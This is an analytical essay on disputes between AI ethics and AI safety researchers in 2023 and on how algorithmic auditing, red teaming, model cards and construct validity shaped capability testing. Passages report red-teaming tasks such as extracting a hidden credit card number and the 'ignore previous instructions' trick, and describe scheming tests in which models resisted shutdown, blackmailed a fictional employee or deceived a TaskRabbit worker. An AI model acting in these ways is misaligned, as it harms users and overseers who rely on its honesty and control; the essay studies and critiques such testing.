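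Gebru and her co-authors replied to the letter on 31 March through the DAIR Institute (2023), a research group she had founded. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking AI-generated media so that people can recognize it, which they had proposed themselves. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these points. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and the design of their models, and to hold them responsible for what the models produce. They didn't ask for tests of dangerous capabilities, probably because they regarded the letter's "powerful digital minds" as imaginary.

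The critics went too far in claiming that the letter addressed none of the harms already happening. Its signatories had mentioned propaganda and lost jobs, and they had proposed marking AI-generated media, which responds to one of the harms the critics listed. However, the letter contained nothing about artists whose work companies had taken, or about workers traumatized by filtering model outputs.

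According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell also objected that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The letter gave no way to measure this. She had a moral objection as well: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leaders from Meta had signed.

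The signatories did not ask for any test, audit or law. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) reported that the center meant the statement to "open up discussion". The article also raised the question of whether the companies' warning was a marketing ploy.

The most careful reply, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), came the same day. Seth Lazar, who would soon join Alondra Nelson in arguing for a sociotechnical approach to safety, wrote it with Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai and Arvind Narayanan, who studies AI's effects on society. They accepted that recent progress had perhaps made it more likely that a future AI system would wipe out humanity, but argued that a global priority must be urgent as well as important. If the company leaders who signed believed that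 their current systems or the next ones might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres at once. The leaders hadn't done so, and presumably thought the danger was some way off and depended on a scientific advance nobody could predict. In that case, the three argued, harms already happening should come first.

This argument leaves out the possibility that a distant danger needs early preparation. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, argued for such preparation in the press release, noting that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19. Lazar and colleagues partly agreed. They favoured precautions against risks that had not yet appeared, and wrote that extreme risks "should be part of that conversation, but they should not dominate it".

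They also argued that people using AI to do harm would become dangerous long before an AI system acting by itself did. This objection is stronger against the statement than against capability testing, because many capability tests already assume a human attacker.

Other critics were blunter. Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, called debating only extinction "an absurd use of our time." Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, said that claims about extinction were redirecting the conversation about AI's effects. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects both remarks and disputes that this distraction occurred. The disagreement also divided colleagues at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Mila members Lajoie and Sridhar criticized the focus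 on a rogue superintelligence.

The Center for AI Safety denied that it had to choose between addressing present and future harms. Hendrycks said that society also had to deal with the immediate risks of misinformation and malicious use. The center's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* found "considerable overlap" between what safety researchers and fairness researchers wanted from regulators. It endorsed two proposals from the AI Now Institute. One would stop developers of general-purpose models from escaping liability with a standard disclaimer. The other would have regulators examine how companies build a model, including its training data, as well as how customers use it.

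Another reason the center supported the rule on training data was that it hoped the rule would slow research into more capable AI. Allies with different motives can pass a law together but may later disagree about how strictly to enforce it.

### Objections to the word "frontier"

When Anderljung and colleagues proposed compulsory safety tests for "frontier" models in July, the word itself became a source of dispute.

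Nerlich (2023), who traced the history of the phrase, quotes their definition of frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities". A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many uses. Because the definition says "could", a law based on it can cover a model that nobody has tested yet. But the definition leaves out COMPAS and the health software that ranked Black patients too low, however many people such systems harm. A government that regulated only frontier AI would miss most of the systems that accountability researchers had audited.

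Other critics disliked the word's associations. Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) connects it with land grabs and gold rushes and argues that talk of new frontiers has long given Americans permission for "imperialism and exploitation". People concerned with catastrophic risk had noticed the problem too. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, mentions one person who associated the term with colonialism, but also notes that it was usually well received in Washington. Developers had already named their trade body the Frontier Model Forum, so anyone else who used the word might seem sympathetic to the industry.

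A similar argument had occurred in 2021, when a Stanford institute introduced the term "foundation models". Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, pointed out that the models already had a name, large language models. In Tech Brew's *Stanford’s foundation models workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021), she called the change "an attempt at erasure", because people searching for the new name would not find the older history. The AI Now Institute later objected in its *Large Scale AI Models* that the label made the models sound like an unquestionable scientific advance.

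### The Bletchley summit

Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organizations and individuals sent the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, an open letter calling it "a missed opportunity". The signatories included Amnesty International, the AI Now Institute and trade union confederations representing tens of millions of workers. They objected to a "closed door event" that concentrated on speculation about the "remote 'existential risks'" of systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules. Their examples of harm included "being fired from your job by algorithm" and unfair treatment when applying for a loan. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) reproduces much of the letter.

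The signatories mainly wanted workers and the communities most exposed to harm to have a place in the discussion. They wrote that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". They did not ask for a particular kind of audit or reject tests of advanced models.

Some people supported both causes. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had signed the pause letter in March, and he announced in *The UK AI Summit* that he had signed this one too. On 25 October the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organization, had published a joint letter calling for three US policies to address both current and future harms.

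At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They described fairness, accountability, privacy and the reduction of bias as "critically important". But they addressed their call for testing to developers of frontier AI, especially those building unusually powerful systems. They welcomed existing international efforts on AI's risks in areas such as housing and employment, without setting out any new programme of audits in those areas.

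A smaller group of governments, without China, met leading AI companies on the second day. They agreed in the UK government's statement *Safety Testing* (2023) that new models needed evaluation before and after release, including for harms to society. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to carry out such tests. The agreement was voluntary, and the statement listed governments and companies as participants, but no unions or civil rights groups.

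The AI Now Institute's *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited but Meaningful Progress* reports that Amba Kak, the institute's executive director, saw "a complete industry capture of this conversation". The list of participants partly supports her, but "complete" is hard to accept because a government that builds its own testing team depends less on what companies tell it.

US Vice President Kamala Harris spoke in London on the summit's first day. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) accepted that AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons could endanger humanity. She then described an older man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She wanted the definition of AI safety broadened to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to individuals to threats to everyone.

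The measures she described included both kinds of evaluation. Under President Biden's new executive order, AI developers would have to give the government their safety test results, and hospitals would have a national programme for reporting unsafe uses of AI. A new US AI Safety Institute would write testing standards. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) also describes a draft policy that would require federal agencies to assess the impact of their AI systems and give people ways to appeal.

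Some accountability researchers distrusted even this broader definition. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, compared it with President Truman's promise to protect Black Americans from "lawless violence". Drawing on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, Chen argued that the promise turned reformers' attention to police procedure and away from violence that the law allowed. He feared that AI campaigners would likewise get only "a routine of technical auditing, evaluation, and risk mitigation", which would do nothing about surveillance or the decline of workers' power. This objection applies equally to bias audits and capability tests.

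Wang (2024) was more hopeful about the shared word "safety", arguing in *Contesting AI Safety* that groups can cooperate under that name without agreeing on what it means. But a system could be safe under one definition and unsafe under another.

### What the two sides were really arguing about

The two communities disagreed partly about what AI could become. The signatories of the pause letter feared systems that would outsmart people, while Gebru and her co-authors saw this as a fantasy that made existing products look more impressive. Lazar and colleagues shared the concern about present harms but did not dismiss the larger danger.

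The two communities were also used to different kinds of evidence. An auditor can count the errors a product makes on darker-skinned women, and other researchers can repeat the count. People who fear that AI could cause human extinction have no past cases to study, so they rely on forecasts, analogies and early warning signs. *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay by Lazar for the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that critics of earlier forecasts about nanotechnology also complained that hypothetical harms were displacing current ones. Requiring documented harm would rule out any action to prevent a first catastrophe. But forecasts are harder to check than error counts, and companies can use alarming ones to advertise their products.

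Competition for money and official attention made these differences more bitter. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the divide as a continuing struggle over these scarce resources. Chen called the safety community well funded and well connected. At the Stanford workshop that November, Shazeda Ahmed of UCLA argued that the community's close ties with effective altruism had helped it grow and spread its ideas, according to *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, from Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society. The risk was that outsiders would have no voice. The other side had supporters too. Harris announced that ten philanthropies had committed an initial $200 million to causes including workers' rights and preventing discrimination.

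Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study offers some evidence that accountability researchers felt they were losing this competition. The few papers that aimed to discredit the other field came more often from ethics, while safety papers more often favored coexistence or tried to connect the two fields. A group whose concerns already get official attention has less reason to attack its rival. But most papers didn't engage with the divide, and a language model classified them, so this is weak evidence about either community's motives.

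Distrust of companies better explains the reaction to the May statement and the summit than the reaction to the pause letter. Lazar and colleagues warned against people who want to "profit from bringing the people fire, and be trusted as the firefighters". But the pause letter's signatories had asked companies in March to stop work, which is hard to explain as product promotion. Musk's role still made critics suspicious. His foundation gave the Future of Life Institute about €3.5 million in 2021, making it the institute's largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. By November his AI company, xAI, was among the developers at the summit's session on testing.

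The dispute was also personal for Gebru and Mitchell, who had co-written "Stochastic Parrots" and led Google's ethical AI team. Google's managers objected to the paper before its publication, and Gebru left in December 2020. Google said she had resigned, while she said the company had fired her. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later. In May 2023, warnings about AI brought their writers worldwide attention, and Google executives were among the signatories.

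## What capability testing took over from algorithmic auditing, and what it left behind

While the two communities argued in 2023, frontier developers were already describing their models in a format that Mitchell and Gebru had helped create at Google. Capability testers share other practices with the accountability tradition. Citations or shared authors establish a direct link for some of these practices, but in other cases both sides copied an older industry.

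### From model cards to system cards

Electronic components come with datasheets that list their operating limits and test results. In 2018, Gebru and several colleagues proposed similar datasheets for the datasets used to train AI. Developers would explain how they had collected the data, whether it concerned people, and whether anyone had reviewed the ethics of collecting it.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a one- to two-page document to accompany a trained model. Its nine sections cover basic details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, performance measures, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations and caveats. Developers would report results separately for each relevant group of people and for combinations of groups.

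The argument for testing combinations of race and gender came partly from a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The company hired women as secretaries, all of them white, and Black people as factory workers, all of them men. Because it hired both women and Black people, the court concluded that it could not have discriminated against Black women.

One of the paper's sample cards describes software that scores how "toxic" an online comment is. The first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth treated these words much more evenly. Mitchell and colleagues thought that producing a card for every launch might help developers find such problems earlier.

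A system card covers a whole product, including the filters and other safeguards around the model. Researchers had proposed system cards for automated decisions in public policy by 2022, a year before OpenAI published one for GPT-4. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites Mitchell's paper when discussing model and system cards together, so the research literature documents this inheritance.

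The content has changed a great deal. OpenAI's 2026 report on Astra gives a good idea of the results a frontier developer now emphasizes, though it is not a system card.

| | Model card as proposed in 2018 | OpenAI's report on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | How one model performs for different groups of people | How Astra performs against an earlier model |
| Main concern | Errors that fall on particular groups | Attacks that the model could carry out |
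| Limits on use | Uses for which the model is unsuitable | Which people get its advanced cyber abilities |
| Who acts on the results | Mostly the reader, who decides whether to use the model | The developer, which applies its own threshold |

Developers did not drop the older subjects all at once. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* credits staff who led evaluations of privacy, economic impact and over-reliance on the model. But OpenAI described GPT-4's training data only as a mixture of publicly available and licensed data. Mitchell and colleagues wanted even secretive companies to give basic figures on the groups represented in their training data.

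Mitchell and colleagues also hoped that people harmed by a model could use its card to seek a remedy. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that such documents serve practitioners and regulators better than the people affected. Reports of capability tests probably have the same problem. Experts whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed thought that the people who write these reports assume a technical audience and that policymakers have little time to read them closely.

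### Company reviews before launch

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji et al., 2022) argued against relying on companies to audit themselves. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) had given companies a detailed method for such internal audits. A company's own auditors, unlike most outsiders, could examine the training data and unfinished versions of a system before launch.

The method has five stages, most of which have a rough counterpart in a capability test under a framework like OpenAI's.

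| Stage | What the company's auditors do | Nearest step in capability testing |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Review the product's purpose and whom it might harm | Describe who might cause harm with the model, and how |
| Mapping | Interview the people building it and list possible failures | Choose tasks that represent the feared harm |
| Artifact collection | Gather model cards, datasheets and design records | No close counterpart |
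| Testing | Try to make the product fail, then rank the risks by likelihood and severity | Bring out the model's best performance |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles, then plan repairs or abandon the product | Compare the results with a threshold, then add safeguards or withhold the model |

This resemblance doesn't establish that Anthropic or OpenAI used the 2020 method when they wrote their frameworks in 2023. Manheim and colleagues discuss both that method and the proposal for extreme-risk testing, but this shows only that some safety researchers knew of the method by 2024. Both sides could have learned the same steps from safety engineering. Raji and colleagues took their steps, including a standard technique for listing how each part of a design might fail, from the aircraft, medical device and finance industries.

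Capability testers went further than algorithmic auditors in setting thresholds for risk. If an audit finds that a product works less well for one group, the product's engineers will want to know how small the gap must be before they can launch. Raji and colleagues had no general answer. They noted that safety engineers usually set a level below which they tolerate a risk, and they hoped that ethics auditors could do something similar. OpenAI's High and Critical ratings are thresholds of this kind, though they are vague.

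The 2020 auditors, however, had a wider question to answer, which included whether a company should build a product at all. One of the paper's two invented examples is a tool that screens families for child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could leave a child in danger, so the company might cancel the project after the audit. The other is a smile-triggered photo booth, which could exclude some autistic people and people from cultures with different customs about smiling. Better training data and a request for permission might be enough to fix the booth.

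Raji and colleagues acknowledged that internal auditors share their employer's interests. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google, including Gebru and Mitchell, whose dispute with its managers came later. A safety team that applies its employer's thresholds is in a similar position.

### Red teaming and bias bounties

Capability testers took red teaming from computer security. In that field, a company hires hackers to attack its system in private so that it can fix weaknesses before criminals find them. AI developers use the same term for attempts to make a model misbehave. For GPT-4, OpenAI named 41 outside participants and said that their work did not mean they endorsed its plans.

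Accountability researchers borrowed a different practice from security, the bug bounty, in which a company pays anyone who reports a flaw in its software. A bias bounty pays for evidence of unfair treatment. Twitter offered one in 2021, when Rumman Chowdhury led its machine-learning ethics team, for bias in the software that cropped users' pictures. Red teams and bias bounties resemble each other because both come from security. They differ mainly in who chooses what to look for. A company normally briefs its red team, while a bounty hunter can raise a problem the company hadn't considered, within the contest's rules.

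A public exercise in August 2023 combined the two traditions. SeedAI, AI Village and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit Chowdhury had co-founded, organized it at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Participants tested language models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. According to the organizers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people took part. They included 220 community college students, and a group called Black Tech Street brought more than 60 Black and Brown residents of the historic Greenwood district.

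Each participant had 50 minutes to attempt as many of the 21 tasks as possible, and independent judges awarded points. Some were security tasks, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, while others were closer to a bias audit. The White House had helped design the exercise, and Mislove (2023), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, wrote that it could uncover discrimination and privacy problems as well as threats to safety.

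ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* gives these success rates from the organizers' 2024 report.

| What participants tried to get from a model | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|
| Faulty mathematics | 76% |
| False geographical information | 61% |
| False legal information | 45% |
| Overcorrection for bias, such as praising a minority but refusing to praise a majority | 40% |
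| A claim that one group of people is worth less than another | 24% |
| An excuse for a human rights violation | 20% |

Participants held more than 17,000 conversations but submitted only 2,702, presumably the ones they thought had worked, so these percentages are not error rates for ordinary use. The table is more useful for comparing tasks, and it suggests that the models were much better protected against open bigotry than against mistakes.

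The best-known trick, telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, failed all 580 times. Asking a question containing a false assumption was more effective. When one participant asked about the effect of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, a model described Qatar's large reserves of high-quality ore, although the country is not a significant producer. Chowdhury thought companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm what users already believe. An ordinary user could cause this failure by accident, so it matters at least as much to an auditor of everyday harm as to a security team.

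The exercise had serious limits as an audit. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the organizers' explanation that the conversations carried no company labels. Some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, and others products with extra layers of protection. Readers could not tell which company had done badly, and no company faced the pressure that *Gender Shades* had put on IBM and Microsoft. Employees of Cohere and Google, whose models were in the test, helped write the report. The organizers said the analysis was independent, but they gave their partners, including companies, an advance copy to review.

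CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) calls the August 2024 follow-up "less flashy and more procedural". *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how 495 hackers examined OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. To win money, participants had to show that the public needed to know more about the model's purpose, abilities or dangers. A panel from OLMo's safety programme then decided whether to change the documentation. This gave outsiders a way to challenge a developer's description of its own model, which a model card alone does not provide.

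### Shared people and institutions

Chowdhury is the clearest personal link between the traditions. In November 2023 she and Markus Anderljung, who had led the proposal to regulate frontier AI, published a paper with eight others on outside scrutiny of frontier models. In October 2024 she gave the keynote at a workshop on outside evaluation organized by researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and Humane Intelligence. According to the blog Freedom to Tinker, she complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". OpenAI's head of red teaming also spoke at the workshop.

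Safety researchers have also published in algorithmic auditing venues. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, co-wrote a 2024 FAccT paper on auditors' access to models. The institute had organized the pause letter a year earlier.

Miles Brundage worked on GPT-4's system card at OpenAI and now speaks for the auditing organization AVERI. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports one of his ideas for paying auditors, a rule that "auditees can pay but not select" them. Raji and her co-authors had also wanted someone other than the company to choose the auditor. They too had drawn on financial auditing, which Brundage cited as a warning, so he may have reached the idea independently.

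The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the firmest link between the two traditions among public bodies. It had measured racial differences in face recognition, and in January 2023 it published a general framework for managing AI risk. That October, President Biden ordered it to build on this framework with guidance for "evaluating and auditing AI capabilities", especially harmful ones, as Manheim and colleagues recount. NIST also became the home of the new US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. NIST has therefore worked on both kinds of evaluation, though this alone doesn't mean its capability testers use the same methods as its face-recognition testers.

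### What capability testers left behind

Most obviously, capability testing left behind the practice of reporting results by subgroup. This is partly reasonable, since an epidemic would threaten everyone and a biological test has no obvious reason to sort its results by race. But a model's safeguards may work less well in some languages than in others, and an average would hide this just as it hid IBM's errors on darker-skinned women. Partly for this reason, Singapore's government held a red-teaming exercise with Humane Intelligence in 2024. The University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024) describes existing efforts as mostly focused on the West.

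The people at risk also have a smaller role. Raji and colleagues wanted marginalized groups to join a company's ethical review because they might notice assumptions that its engineers had missed. Manheim and colleagues found that people harmed by algorithms rarely help set audit standards. Residents of Greenwood took part at DEF CON, but a secret test of whether a model can help with biological weapons can't recruit the public in the same way. The public could still have a say in which risks come first and how much risk is acceptable.

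Capability testers have mostly given up uninvited testing as well. Anyone can examine a model whose parameters are free to download, but testing an unreleased model, or one without its safeguards, requires the developer's agreement. An auditor testing for bias in a product already on sale doesn't always need that agreement.

Capability testing makes almost no provision for redress, meaning repair or compensation for people who have suffered harm. The tests are meant to prevent harm, so at first there is nobody to compensate. But if an AI agent breaks into a company's network, the company suffers a loss, and a published cyber rating does not entitle it to payment.

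### What came back to the auditors

Algorithmic auditing has also borrowed from capability testing. Traditional auditors give a system ordinary inputs and count its errors, but the participants at DEF CON searched for the wording most likely to produce a biased answer, as capability testers do when they elicit a dangerous ability. This can expose problems that a standard list of questions would miss, but it is a poor way to measure how often users encounter them, so auditors still need to count errors on ordinary inputs.

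Audit cards use the accountability tradition's format to describe the evaluation itself. Staufer and colleagues designed them for any kind of AI audit, and two of the team worked on the project through an AI safety training programme. On each card, evaluators would state who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The researchers based this list on 25 earlier papers, including the 2020 internal audit method and the 2023 proposal for extreme-risk testing.

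They then scored 20 reports on frontier systems, published from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for the choice and payment of evaluators and similar safeguards. The scores measure only disclosure, so a careful test with a brief report would score poorly. Thirteen of the 20 reports did not specify what access or resources the evaluators had, and none explained what changes to the model would make the results out of date.

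## Whether a test of a model shows what it will do in the world

A reader could learn from a complete audit card exactly how evaluators ran a test and still not know whether the result will hold once people use the model. The two traditions make different assumptions about this. Accountability researchers generally treat harm as a property of a system in use, because the same software can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. Capability testers think some abilities are dangerous almost anywhere people have access to them, so they expect to learn something important from testing the model alone.

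McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, use the neutral terms "downstream" and "upstream" for these concerns. Engineers assessing the downstream safety of a self-driving car consider the roads, speed limits and weather it will meet. People assessing the upstream safety of a language model ask whether it could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, whatever product it is used in.

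In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for looking at how a model's output is used. Their main example is a phishing email, which may contain only an urgent deadline and a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which is never shown to the model. A developer could stop a model from writing such emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Similarly, most questions a would-be bioterrorist would ask are ordinary biology questions. Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

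They still see a use for testing. People can always misuse a model, they argue, so testers should find out what new things it lets attackers do and warn the people who run email filters and other defences. Capability testers want that warning too, but they also want the developer to hold back or restrict the model. A reply, *AI Safety Is Sometimes a Model Property*, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful. This seems right. The phishing argument works because everybody needs to write emails, but it is much weaker for an ability that very few customers need, such as building attacks on unreported browser flaws.

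### What construct validity means

A test is useful only if it measures what people think it measures. Social scientists call this construct validity, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought the idea into research on algorithmic fairness.

No instrument directly measures a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending, so researchers infer these from things they can observe, such as pupils' test scores or arrests. Each inference rests on an assumption, and Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms in the fairness literature come from unchecked assumptions. The makers of COMPAS defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Police arrest some innocent people and never catch some guilty ones, so a score could predict arrests perfectly and still be wrong about who commits crimes. The developers of the health software that ranked Black patients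 too low made the same kind of mistake when they used cost as a measure of need.

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. The last column of the table shows how each applies to an imagined test of a model's hacking ability.

| Aspect | What it concerns | Question about a hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Whether the results look plausible | Do security experts believe the ranking of models? |
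| Content validity | Whether the test covers the whole of the thing measured and nothing else | Does it include getting into a network as well as moving around inside one? |
| Convergent validity | Agreement with other measures that researchers have already validated | Do the same models do well on a different, validated test? |
| Discriminant validity | Whether the results reflect something else | Could a model score well because it saw the answers in training? |
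| Predictive validity | Whether the results predict related facts outside the test | Do attackers succeed more often with higher-scoring models? |
| Hypothesis validity | Whether the results support what researchers already expect | Do models do worse against better-defended networks? |
| Consequential validity | What happens because people use the measure | Do developers start training models to pass? |

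Validity is a matter of degree, and agreement between tests can be misleading. COMPAS scores would probably agree with scores from other tools based on arrests, because all of them would share the flaws of arrest data. Similarly, a model could score at an expert level on a dozen biology quizzes that all leave out laboratory work.

Measures also need to be reliable, meaning they give similar results when the thing measured hasn't changed. One experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 under a test-based rating system and 96 the following year. The size of that change is enough to show that something was wrong with the rating.

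### From fairness research to generative AI

Wallach and Jacobs later joined a larger group to apply these ideas to chatbots and similar systems. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) separate four things that AI researchers tend to conflate: a broad idea, an explicit definition of it, the instrument that measures it, and the measurements. For example, to measure how much demeaning text a chatbot produces, researchers must first decide which social groups to consider and which patterns of language count as demeaning, such as comparing people to animals. They can then write instructions for the people who will count those patterns.

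Wallach and colleagues write that researchers often go straight from a broad idea to an instrument for measuring it. Tests of mathematical reasoning, for example, start from different notions of what it is. On some of these tests, scores have also correlated with how often particular numbers appeared in the training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning. Wallach and colleagues add that an instrument that is valid in one context may not be valid in another, so its users have to check its validity again whenever they use it in a new context.

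The same discipline would help capability testers. The question "Can this model help someone make a biological weapon?" is broad. A definition would have to specify whether the person is a novice or a virologist, which steps they need help with, and what help is available without the model. Different choices can give very different answers. Keeping the definition separate also lets people who can't read the test's code argue about whether the test measures the right danger.

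Citations show how the idea spread. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's list to examine language models that grade other models' answers, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites their work in a study of how to evaluate AI agents. Jacobs and Wallach had drawn on decades of work in psychology, education and political science, so fairness researchers spread the idea rather than invented it.

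### Ape language and tests for scheming

Some of the sharpest criticism of this kind came from within capability testing. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at AISI, examines tests for "scheming", meaning that a model covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. It compares these tests with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and some researchers believed conversation with apes was close. When Herb Terrace recorded sessions with his own chimpanzee, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs, and funding for this research collapsed after he published.

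Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in the scheming research: reliance on anecdotes, a lack of hypotheses and control conditions, unclear theory, and exaggerated conclusions. As an example of an anecdote, they cite GPT-4's deception of a TaskRabbit worker. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. The full exchange isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how strongly the researcher hinted at lying.

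Their point about controls is easiest to see in tests that tell a model to finish some problems but also to shut down. If the model sometimes keeps working, it may have a wish to survive, or it may be confused by contradictory instructions. A model might waver in the same way if told to recommend one dessert and also told that another was better. Without running the dessert version too, nobody knows which explanation is right.

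Summerfield and colleagues also object to treating an ability as a tendency. In an Anthropic test, models read a fictional company's emails and learned that an employee planned to switch them off and was having an affair. Some threatened to expose him. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the lead researcher, Aengus Lynch, said the team had deliberately closed off the alternatives to blackmail. If a model tried to email the chief executive, the researchers added a line saying that the executive was on a plane. The test therefore showed that a model can choose blackmail, but provided almost no evidence of how often one would do so in an ordinary office.

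The researchers who ran these tests mostly accept that. Lynch said he wanted a shocking demonstration to educate people about the risk, and his colleague Evan Hubinger said they had prominently described the work as a stress test. Sören Mindermann, another of the researchers, objected that the criticisms don't apply to every study, but Summerfield and colleagues had already acknowledged this. AISI's researchers also did not claim that scheming was impossible or even unlikely in future models.

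The defence is sound when a test is cited only to show that a behaviour is possible, but not when it is cited as evidence that the behaviour is common. Claims that go beyond the evidence also appear outside research on scheming. Harry Mayne of Oxford told Transformer about a review of 445 AI evaluations in many fields, in which he and his colleagues found that papers often failed to define their concepts and claimed more than their evidence supported.

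### 153 novices in a biology laboratory

In biology, researchers have also checked whether models with high test scores help people in practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers gave 77 of them access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The models ran without safety filters.

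Over eight weeks, participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The core sequence consisted of growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a laboratory virus that carried a fluorescent marker. Together, these three tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

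| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among those with good attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the first row means very little, because one more success in the group with models would have made the two rates nearly equal. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore far from evidence that the models didn't help.

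Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results from all five tasks, including pipetting and measuring RNA. They estimated that novices with a model were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so a model might have slightly hindered novices or more than doubled their chance of success. They had not originally planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Other results also suggested modest help. The group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps, and its members grew cells successfully about six days sooner.

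Written tests had suggested a much larger effect. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biology problems they solved at a computer. The novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets of problems with an expert comparison. The two studies measured different things, so 4.16 and 1.42 are not rival estimates of one number. But a forecast of laboratory success based on the computer result would have been too high.

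Manual skill is probably part of the reason. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models also gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices have trouble noticing such errors. People also didn't use the models as well as they could have. In the trial, 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded a picture to one, and in Zhang's study the models often did better alone than with a novice's help.

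The trial partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim in AI Snake Oil that laboratory work, not information, is the hard part for a bioterrorist. But they named keeping cells alive as one obstacle, and more than half of the novices did that with only the internet to help them, so people who rightly stress practice can still misjudge which step will stop an amateur.

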